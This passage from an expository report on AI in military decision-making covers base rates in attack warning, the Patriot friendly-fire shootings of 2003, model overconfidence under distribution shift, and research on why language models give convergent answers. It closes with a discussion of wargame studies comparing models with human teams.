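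The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent, so three photographs of the same hospital should count as one report. Schweitzer asked analysts who saw overlapping items to rate only one of them. Software that collects reports from many sensors needs a similar rule, or it will count one convoy several times.

### When the historical rate is right

The figure of 17 per cent is low, but it is correct if the new build-up resembles the old ones. Of 1,000 such build-ups, 50 would precede attacks and 950 would be exercises. Field hospitals would appear before 80 per cent of the attacks, or 40, and during 20 per cent of the exercises, or 190. An attack would therefore follow 40 of the 230 sightings, or 17 per cent. A headquarters that ignored the base rate would call all 230 probable attacks and be wrong 190 times.

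A 17 per cent chance of invasion may still justify moving a reserve or cancelling leave. That decision depends on how much harm would come from preparing needlessly or from failing to prepare, and a commander can make it only if the software displays the smaller probability.

The historical rate misleads when something has changed that the old cases do not reflect. The neighbour's government may have decided on war last month, or it may have held exercises every autumn so that nobody would react to preparations for a real attack. Zlotnick writes that evidence about a government's policy loses value with time because governments reconsider. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, but an analyst could not treat this as a permanent commitment.

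If the base rate is the only thing out of date, a staff can correct the model's estimate without retraining it. A staff that now considers attack and exercise equally likely can multiply the model's odds of an attack by 19, the ratio between the new prior odds (1:1) and the old ones (5:95). This gives an 80 per cent probability of attack. The correction works only if field hospitals are still four times as likely before an attack as before an exercise.

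Zlotnick also describes how new evidence can stop changing an analyst's estimate just before a war. Suppose a large country threatens a small one for weeks, then moves troops to the border. By then, the only way the analyst can still imagine no invasion is if the large country is applying extreme pressure and will stop just short of invading. Troop movements are almost as likely under that explanation as under invasion, so *L* is close to 1 and the odds hardly change, even though the same movements look like an obvious warning after the war begins.

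Warning methods are hard to test on the cases that matter, because the status quo usually continues. Schweitzer reports that none of the wars the CIA's studies tracked broke out, as the studies had predicted. A model trained on such a record could be right nearly every week, and still no one would know whether it would detect an attack.

### Why confidence stays high in unfamiliar conditions

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. Engineers can check this on past data held back from training, but *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) found that good calibration on such data does not guarantee good calibration once conditions change.

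Part of the reason is mathematical. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows how a very common kind of neural network becomes overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The network's scores bend in many places near the training examples, but far away each score follows a straight line. Lines with different slopes keep moving apart, and softmax turns the growing gap into a probability that approaches 100 per cent. The proof covers almost every direction away from the data.

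Suppose a model that chooses between withdrawal and attack has learned from convoys of 5 to 40 vehicles, and that the score gap in favour of withdrawal grows by 0.1 for every vehicle above ten. With 30 vehicles, the gap is 2 and the model gives withdrawal a probability of 88 per cent. With 80 vehicles, twice the largest number in its training data, the gap is 7 and the probability is 99.9 per cent. The extra vehicles only strengthen the model's preference for withdrawal, whereas a person might wonder why a battalion that never had more than 40 vehicles suddenly has 80.

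The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a limit. For images, Hein and colleagues reduced false confidence by adding random noise images to the training data and requiring the model to assign equal probability to every class when shown one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the model's list. It proves that, far from the training data, this class comes to dominate the original ones in the kind of network Hein and colleagues studied. The extra class is a mathematical version of Moltke's fourth course, but it does not indicate what that course might be.

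More recent work has improved calibration under changed conditions but has not solved the problem. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them after real changes, such as a hospital switching to a different scanner. Calibration improved when they averaged several models or started from a large model already trained on other images. But improving calibration in changed conditions often worsened it in familiar ones, so a headquarters may have to choose which it needs more. Language models have the same problem. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) trains one on a set of science questions, checks its confidence on other question sets, and presents a method to keep that confidence reliable.

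None of these methods can detect a change in what familiar evidence means, such as when radio silence becomes routine. The model will still report 82 per cent for withdrawal after the change, and warnings of unfamiliar input don't help either.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Investigators documented both cases in unusual detail. In each, a program put an ambiguous object into one of a few categories, although the program was rule-based rather than trained.

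On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), its criteria for such missiles were very broad because the designers had based them on the many types available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

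The aircraft also did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its transponder had lost power. The computer treated the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy missile, but this is weak evidence if friendly transponders often fail. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises. The crew had about one minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

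Base rates made such an error more likely. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in thirty days and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Even if each missile were 1,000 times as likely as each friendly flight to trigger a warning, the odds would be more than four to one that a given warning came from a friendly aircraft. The ratio of flights to missiles is an average for the whole campaign, and a battery under attack would face different odds, but it shows how reliable a warning has to be when enemies are rare.

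Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was not flying. A rule against firing at aeroplanes would not have saved the Tornado by itself, because the screen did not show an aeroplane.

In the second case, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Since the Tornado's loss, crews had kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that a battalion officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but did not realise or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. One battery fired at once. Its interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a U.S. Navy F-18 in the area and destroyed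 it.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that height, there was little a computer could confuse with a warhead. Patriot used logic adapted from Safeguard, but worked lower down, among ordinary air traffic. Although Patriot never learned from data, this change of environment is a form of distribution shift. The logic worked well against ballistic missiles, which it was designed to intercept. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened its assigned areas, and at least eight of the engagements succeeded.

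It is less clear how much the crews could see. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) argues that the crews could see the contrary signs but gave them too little weight. The British inquiry partly supports this, since it found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. But it also found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider view of the airspace that would have made them more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly.

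### Raven Sentry and the hotel cameras

American intelligence officers in Afghanistan began building a warning system called Raven Sentry in 2019, as troop withdrawals left them with fewer people and sensors. They trained it on records of earlier insurgent attacks, and it used openly available information, such as weather, the calendar and activity at places where insurgents had gathered before, to estimate where attacks were likely. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel, wrote in the journal *Parameters* in 2024 that the system was about 70 per cent accurate by October 2020. It went out of use when American forces withdrew in August 2021.

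Raven Sentry worked in conditions that suit a trained model, with many past attacks to learn from, a recurring fighting season and a narrow question. Even so, a commander can't tell from an accuracy figure alone how many attacks the system missed or how many quiet districts it flagged. The project also ended before anyone could learn how it would perform against insurgents who knew about it and changed their habits.

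Talbert, a U.S. Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes an exercise in which one person did change his habits. The team playing the enemy used a model to watch a hotel's surveillance cameras. A member of the other team left by a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head down. He no longer matched the patterns the model had learned, so the model ranked that camera below others with stronger matches. Later, another sensor suggested that he had left the building. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by the uneven way he carried his weight.

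The model worked as designed. A low match score can mean that the person on camera is someone else or that the model cannot identify the person, and ranking by score does not distinguish between these cases. The analyst recovered the lost explanation because a second sensor pointed to it and the recording still existed. Talbert offers the story as an illustration, not as proof of a general rule.

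### The exercise in which nobody mentioned Taiwan

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an exercise at the U.S. Army War College on 1 July 2025. The exercise suggests that language models can have the closed-list problem, even though they have no fixed list of answers and can write any explanation that words can express.

Army strategists taking their basic course had to develop American policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. They had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it. But the facilitator noticed that Taiwan had not come up at any point, either among the students or in the model's output. It was not in the scenario either. The facilitator added that student proposals had tended to omit Taiwan since it became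 less prominent in the news.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could not supply a consideration that nothing in its input pointed to. The exercise supports the weaker claim that a model used in the ordinary way may fail to point out what a group has overlooked. Taiwan appears in a vast amount of writing about China and the United States, so a language model trained on that writing has encountered it. The students missed it as well, and the facilitator noticed the omission partly by comparing them with earlier classes, which is reasoning from past cases.

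A fairer test would give the same scenario to several models many times, with and without asking them to consider neglected regional interests, and count how often Taiwan appears. A result from one group using one model could reflect either a limit of the technology or a poor prompt. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". Their evidence also includes a game on 18 July in which a team relied too much on a machine's first suggestion.

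### Can a model reach an explanation without precedent?

Wilcox and Metcalf also argue, independently of the exercise, that generative models reason by induction, predicting from past observations. Command requires abduction, which they describe as drawing inferences about problems that have no precedent. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War onwards and found no meaningful pattern. If there is no pattern, a machine that works by finding patterns has nothing to work from, and it will tend to suppress novel recommendations when a commander needs them.

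This argument is partly convincing, because a classifier limited to six intention labels cannot output a seventh, and a base rate cannot include an event that has not yet happened. But the claim that models can only recombine human records is too strong, because a program can also generate its own experience by playing against itself, a method called self-play. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used self-play to reach superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, starting from the rules without any human games.

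Wilcox and Metcalf anticipate the example and reply that simulations still depend largely on the available data, so a bad starting point leads to false lessons. This is a strong reply for war. AlphaZero's rules were exactly the rules of chess, and they determined who had won. A military program has to get its rules from somewhere, and the Swedish planner got them from a table of losses. If such a table is out of date, a program trained on a million simulated battles will learn to beat an enemy that no longer exists, and its plans might fail even if they are highly original.

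Mathematics is a harder test, because new results need ideas that nobody has written down. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and a separate program scores what they produce. The system worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a collection of 512 points, when the largest previously known had 496. In 2025 a later system from the same company, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Whatever its other limits, induction evidently does not prevent a model from finding something that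 specialists had missed for decades.

Both systems succeeded with the help of a program that automatically tested every candidate, for example by confirming that no three points lay in a line. A headquarters has no such program. Automatic testing lets software try thousands of ideas, discard the ones that fail and keep the one that works, without anyone having to trust the software's confidence. Without the test scores, there would have been no way to separate FunSearch's few good programs from the rest.

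No program can check the sentence "the enemy is withdrawing" in that way. The answer comes later and only once, and the enemy may be working to delay it. Software can check whether the brigade is able to carry out parts of its plan, such as whether a bridge will carry a tank or whether the fuel will last, but it can't check whether the brigade has understood its opponent. Human analysts can't check this either, and the CIA's experience of warning shows that they often explain away signs that later seem obvious.

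The lack of a checker matters most when a model has to pick one explanation and attach a high probability to it, and less when it only has to suggest explanations for people to investigate. A brigade could ask a language model for ten reasons why thirty vehicles might leave a town at night, including some not found in any past campaign. Most would be wrong, but that would do little harm. The staff could then send a drone over the wood before planning a pursuit.

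## Why language models give similar answers to open questions

Output convergence is the tendency of a language model, or of several models, to give similar answers to a question with many good answers. A brigade that asks a model for ten plans to cross a river gains little if nine use the same bridge. Researchers have measured convergence mainly by asking models for metaphors, mottos and the names of everyday things. They find that a few answers often dominate, but disagree about how much of this is unique to models and which part of training causes it.

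### From pretraining to sampling

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can change how often the model gives a particular answer. Pretraining, the prediction of text fragments described earlier, produces a base model, which continues any text a user gives it. Given a request for a river-crossing plan, it may continue with a plan, a second request or a page of a novel.

In instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, developers teach the model to respond to requests by training it on requests paired with good answers. People write some of these answers, and other language models, called teachers, generate many others.

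In preference training, developers collect comparisons between answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a simpler method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. Developers can also reward correct answers when a program can check them, such as the solution to a sum.

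When someone uses the finished model, the software samples each fragment of the answer, choosing at random among the possible continuations according to the probabilities the model gives them. A plan with a probability of 1 per cent will therefore appear in about one draft in a hundred.

### How a small difference in reward can remove a plan

If developers trained a model only to maximise its average reward, it would score best by giving the single highest-scoring answer every time, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. If that answer scored 1, sometimes giving another that scored 0.99 would lower the average.

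Developers usually counter this with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reward training. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × *D*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and equals zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. This goal has an exact optimum, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out in full:

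*P*<sub>new</sub>(*y*) = *P*<sub>old</sub>(*y*) × *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/β</sup> / *Z*

Here *y* is an answer, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *Z* is the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>.

For the brigade at the river, suppose the reference model generates three usable plans with the probabilities below, the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and β is 0.1.

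| Plan | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack over the southern bridge | 0.5 | 1.0 | 11,013 | 0.92 |
| Cross at the ford | 0.3 | 0.8 | 894 | 0.07 |
| Cut the road behind the town | 0.2 | 0.6 | 81 | 0.01 |

The reward model scores the ford only slightly below the bridge, but training nearly removes the ford plan because the reward is in the exponent. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring plan by about 7, and a gap of 0.4 multiplies them by about 55. Before this training, a staff that asked for ten separate drafts would have had an 89 per cent chance of seeing the road-cutting plan at least once. Afterwards that chance is about 7 per cent, and the chance that all ten drafts attack over the southern bridge is 43 per cent.

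If the penalty were stronger, with β at 1 instead of 0.1, the three probabilities would stay close to where they started, at 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. In experiments for *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), diversity kept falling without a penalty, while adding one preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards less diversity to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove.

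Equal rewards do not restore variety either. If all three plans scored 1.0, the formula would leave their probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a plan that was rare before training would stay rare even though it scored as well as the others. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) identifies equal rewards and a weak penalty as common settings in which the training target itself concentrates on few answers.

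*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. It proves that any answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, and treats this as protection against collapse. The road-cutting plan meets that standard with a probability of 0.7 per cent, but few staffs would ask for enough drafts to see it.

### A hundred questions put to more than seventy models

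In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues report the best-known measurement of convergence. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and had more than 70 models each answer every chosen request 50 times. The paper gives detailed results for 25 of the models.

The researchers compared answers using embeddings. An embedding program turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content get similar lists. A standard formula then gives each pair of texts a similarity score, with a maximum of 1. Random pairs of answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But when one model answered the same question 50 times, the average score exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

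Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The similarity was 0.81 between answers from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in China and the United States, and the two models used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river.

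Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and compared these ratings with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores agreed much less well with the human ratings when people considered answers about equally good. A gap of 0.2 between the scores for the bridge and the ford might therefore reflect no difference that an officer would care about, but under the formula, training would still multiply the odds by 7.

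Jiang and colleagues suggest that the similarity may come from shared training data or contamination by text from other models, but their study did not establish a cause, and they leave the question to later work.

### The dispute over the similarity scores

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison with random pairs of answers was too easy. An answer about a new religion and an answer about oxygen in the air share no topic, vocabulary or format, so they score low on similarity. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score much higher, even if they express different ideas.

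To see how much higher, they sorted the original study's answers by idea, once using the embeddings and once by having a language model label each text's main idea. They then scored pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical score was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

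Some of the effect remains, since 61 per cent of pairs of answers to the same question in the original study had a similarity above 0.8 under one sampling method, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Shared style could explain part of what remains. A comparison with human answers would help to settle how much, but the original study did not include one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing site, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

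The critique also corrects the river example. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of metaphors, time as a river and time as a weaver. In the data they shared with their critics, the river appears in 90 per cent of answers and weaving in 3 per cent, alongside many other rare images. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in 750 new answers from 15 recent models, with the river in 81 per cent. They also tested eleven other topics and found that answers about time were among the least varied.

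Their correction affects whether a user can get other answers without retraining the model. Retraining would be the only way to get a third idea from a model that could produce only two. But if the model gives one answer most of the time and many others rarely, a user may be able to get the rare ones.

### One-word answers and a human comparison

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave each model 96 short requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each request eight times. Two answers match only if the word is the same, so the comparison uses no embeddings and shared style cannot raise the score. An early version from July 2026 covered 44 models, and the October version covers 105, including some from the GPT-6 and Claude 5 generations.

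Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees named, and hammer 95 per cent of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. When the request was just to pick a word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". The top answer was the most common of the available English words in only 14 categories, so word frequency alone does not explain these favourites.

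Parikh also compared the models' answers in 20 of the categories with those from a psychology study in which American undergraduates listed examples around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20. On average, the top answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students' first answers. The comparison is imperfect because the students wrote lists and came from a narrow group. Countries were a clear exception, as 66 per cent of students named the United States while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others.

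When models didn't give the most common answer, they often gave the same second answer. Mustard, for example, made up 91 per cent of the condiment answers other than ketchup. If military plans follow the same pattern, a staff that rejects one model's first plan and asks a different model for an alternative could run into the same problem.

The census resolves the objection about embeddings only for very small choices. A one-word answer shows which option a model picks when nothing in the request favours any of them, whereas a request for a plan includes a mission, a map and a list of units, which all give grounds for choosing one plan over another.

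### Which stage narrows the answers

Researchers need versions of a model from every stage of its training to find where its answers become less varied. Most companies do not release the intermediate versions, so the evidence comes from a few open models, mainly the Olmo 3 family.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. Each version answered every prompt 16 times. Diversity here means the average distance between the embeddings of those answers, as a share of the same average for the base model. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly.

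| Stage | Diversity left, Think | Diversity left, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| After instruction tuning | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Two teacher models supplied the examples for Think's instruction tuning. The developers built Instruct by training the tuned Think model further on examples from a wider range of sources, and its diversity was higher afterward. Instruct therefore had more diversity than Think before DPO, and it lost more during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data largely determines when diversity falls and how sharply. The mix seems to have less effect on the final level of diversity, which was about the same in both versions.

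The objection about random pairs applies less to these figures, because they compare versions of one model on the same prompts. But the figures depend on how much the base model's outputs vary, and that variation sometimes comes from outputs that don't answer the prompt.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the similarity to pretraining. They also found strong convergence straight after instruction tuning, but suspected that tuning had only exposed existing preferences. To test this, they tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics used in the test. The tuned model still favoured a particular image on four of the five topics.

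The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the image that the model already preferred, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of later answers. When it used the model's sixth most common image, the figure was 1 to 12 per cent. The model did not learn a food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, although it did learn one for time after five to seven copies.

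Base models also tended to repeat the same image when the prompt resembled a chatbot's reply. Fortier and colleagues put the words "Sure! Happy to help." before a half-finished metaphor about time, and Llama's base model used a river in 87 per cent of completions. Its answers were more varied without those words. The base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 usually called time a thief instead. Tuning sometimes changed a model's most common image. For nostalgia, Llama's base model most often used a time machine, while the tuned version most often used a photograph.

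Parikh's results partly support both accounts. In the largest Olmo model he tested, the share of answers that matched the most common answer across the 105 models rose from 23 per cent in the base model to 54 per cent after instruction tuning, and changed little in later stages. But the base model already gave that answer the highest probability among the leading candidates in 68 per cent of categories. The word "serendipity" is harder to explain if tuning only exposes existing preferences, because the base model never chose it in 199 attempts, yet it was the most common answer after instruction tuning, at 14 per cent.

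On balance, pretraining seems to supply most of the preferences, and instruction tuning makes the model stick to some of them. As a remedy, Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to use examples from more teachers, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied examples will solve the problem. Neither group retrained a full-size model on more varied data to test this.

The formula for reward training implies that the later stages play a larger role in reducing diversity than most of these measurements show. This may be because the formula describes the optimum, and real training can stop well before reaching it. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning or DPO, and these kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity. On a set of school mathematics problems, however, the Instruct version lost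 37 per cent of the base model's diversity in the reinforcement learning stage alone, because the reward favoured one dominant solution method.

### Losing errors and losing options

Less diverse output can be an improvement. If a base model proposes ten plans and six of them send tanks over a bridge too weak to carry them, training that removes those six narrows the output and helps the staff. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues more generally that output can become more concentrated after reinforcement learning without losing variety among the correct answers.

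Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity among all answers, then among only the correct ones. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent of the loss of diversity remained among correct programs, so nearly all the loss came from the removal of errors. On a test of following detailed instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained, and in mathematics, 57 to 64 per cent did.

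The models that kept the most variety were much less accurate. On the school mathematics problems, the versions without instruction tuning got 50 to 61 per cent right on the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost about 63 per cent of the base model's diversity, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories more than 97 per cent of the time. A headquarters would probably choose the better model and look for variety in other ways.

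Varied wording can hide how similar the answers are in meaning. On the story task, a measure of vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and Think, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In a headquarters, the equivalent would be eight well-written plans with different names and phrasing that all attack over the southern bridge.

Agreement between drafts can also mislead. On questions that test common misconceptions, choosing the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models tended to repeat the misconception. Ten drafts that come from one set of preferences are not ten independent opinions, so an officer who sees the same plan in nine of them might wrongly take this as confirmation.

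### What temperature and prompting can restore

Temperature, *T*, is a setting that controls how evenly the random draw is spread across the possible answers. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and near 0 the model almost always gives its most probable answer.

A temperature of 5 would change the probabilities of the three plans at the river from 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, nearly their values before reward training. But software applies temperature to each fragment of text, not to whole plans, so a high setting also makes nonsense more likely. If each fragment has a 1 per cent chance of being nonsensical, a plan of 300 fragments has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one nonsensical fragment.

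Temperature also cannot change the order in which a model ranks the options. If the model ranks the bridge above the ford for a bad reason, it will do so at every setting. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested this limit on a small Llama model that answered opinion surveys. The average distance between the model's answers and those of the public was 0.22, and the best single temperature reduced it only to 0.17.

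Another common setting, top-p sampling, can remove rare options completely. At a value of 0.9, which several of these studies used, the software keeps the most likely fragments until their probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent and discards the rest. If the next word in a draft could be "bridge", "ford" or "road", with probabilities of 92, 7 and 1 per cent, the software would always choose "bridge" because it exceeds 90 per cent alone.

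A staff may be unable to control these settings. Parikh asked for a temperature of 0, which should remove most of the variation between runs, but the answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

Changing the prompt has a larger but still limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the metaphor request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five made the embeddings more varied. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. However, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

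Parikh found a similar pattern when asking 44 models to name a fruit. They named only 4 different fruits, and 12 when asked for an unusual one. But durian made up 44 per cent of the answers to the second request, and the three most common fruits made up 84 per cent. A staff that asks for an unconventional plan may likewise get one that the model often gives in response to such requests.

Turning off Think's written reasoning left the diversity of its answers almost unchanged and made them less accurate. In the one-word census, however, 22 of 25 models gave less conventional answers with reasoning off. Prompts that list the options to cover, and programs that search for different plans, do more than rewording the prompt.

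### From metaphors to military plans

None of these studies tested military plans. A metaphor about time can use almost any image, whereas a plan has to fit the ground, the forces and the enemy. Those details could push a model away from its stock answers. A ford on the map, for example, is a reason to consider crossing there. The details could also make one plan look slightly better than the rest, which is when reward training narrows the output most.

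Planning tools also put doctrine in the prompt, as COA-GPT does with six forms of manoeuvre. The closest evidence on how this affects answers comes from an experiment by Fortier and colleagues, who placed a few example metaphors before the request. Examples about nature led the base models to produce more metaphors about mist, seeds and fog. Conventional examples could make the answers more alike, while unusual ones made them moderately more varied.

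Doctrine is conventional by design, so worked examples from a manual may make every plan follow the same pattern. A list of six forms of manoeuvre could make the plans more varied if the model drafts one for each, but it would be unlikely to prompt a plan that fits none of the six. The experiment used short metaphors and untuned models, so it shows only that examples in a prompt can shift what a model prefers. Researchers have also recorded the choices that models make in crisis wargames, which are closer to military command.

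Convergence would be harder to measure among plans than among metaphors. Two plans in the Army's format share headings, unit names and standard phrases, so their embeddings might be close even if one crosses at the bridge and the other at the ford. Officers would need to compare the plans by content, such as the main effort, the crossing point and the timing. They would also need plans from human staffs for the same mission, because officers who learned from the same manual may also write similar plans.

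## How varied the models' choices are in wargames and what an opponent can learn

Wargame studies record which actions models choose in a military crisis. Their results are easy to misread because variety can mean three things: how much one model's choices change across repeated runs of the same situation, how much choices differ between models in that situation, and how much they differ between human players or teams.

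The amount of disagreement between models can be very different from the amount of variation in one model's choices. If one model always attacks over the southern bridge and another always uses the ford, the two disagree completely, but neither varies. A headquarters that uses only one of them will see the same plan every time.

### Expert teams and simulated teams

In *Human vs. Machine*, an early study, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with people. They recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the American president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. An American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels, and in the second move a new American weapon misfired and killed or injured some of the militia crews. Each team could choose from 21 actions over the two moves.

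Three OpenAI models, all long superseded, played the same game. For each simulated team, one model wrote the discussion among six players and then the team's decision. For 16 of the 21 actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss the options to reach agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the actions they chose. A staff that asked these models to plan first as a cautious commander and then as a bold one might have received similar advice both times.

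The study also gives some indication of how much whole teams differed from one another. In the second move, 94 per cent of the human teams that had begun aggressively chose aggressive actions, compared with 65 per cent of those that had begun with de-escalation. For GPT-4o, the figures were 100 and 86 per cent. The human teams therefore split more clearly than GPT-4o's into hawkish and cautious ones, although the margins of error are wide. GPT-4's figures, 99 and 73 per cent, were close to the human ones.

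### Six models and groups of students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four exercises that American universities had run for students, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each student group played one country or organisation. Every round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a menu of three to six options. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, received the same briefings and menus.

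The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>observed</sub> / *D*<sub>expected</sub>

*D*<sub>observed</sub> is how often the players disagree, and *D*<sub>expected</sub> is how often they would disagree by chance. α is 1 when the players always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If players disagree on 45 per cent of choices when chance would produce 75 per cent, α is 0.40, even though 55 per cent of their choices are identical.

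The six models agreed moderately with one another, with an alpha of 0.41. Alpha was 0.39 when the students were added as a seventh player, but with about 108 decisions in the exercises, a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

The gap understates the difference between models and students, because only 6 of the 21 pairs among seven players include the students. If alpha were a simple average over pairs, the pairs with students would average about 0.34, compared with 0.41 for pairs of models, which is still a modest difference. The study also recorded only one student choice for each decision, so it cannot show whether ten student groups would have varied more than ten models.

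In the first round, each model matched the students' choices between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about what random picks from such menus would achieve. Part of the fall may come from the procedure, because students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas under the printed prompt a model chooses for both rounds in one answer.

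The models' reasons were more alike than their actions. GPT-4o labelled stability and de-escalation as the main argument in 34 to 38 per cent of each model's explanations. An officer who consulted several of these models might get different recommendations with much the same justification.

### Models with different characters

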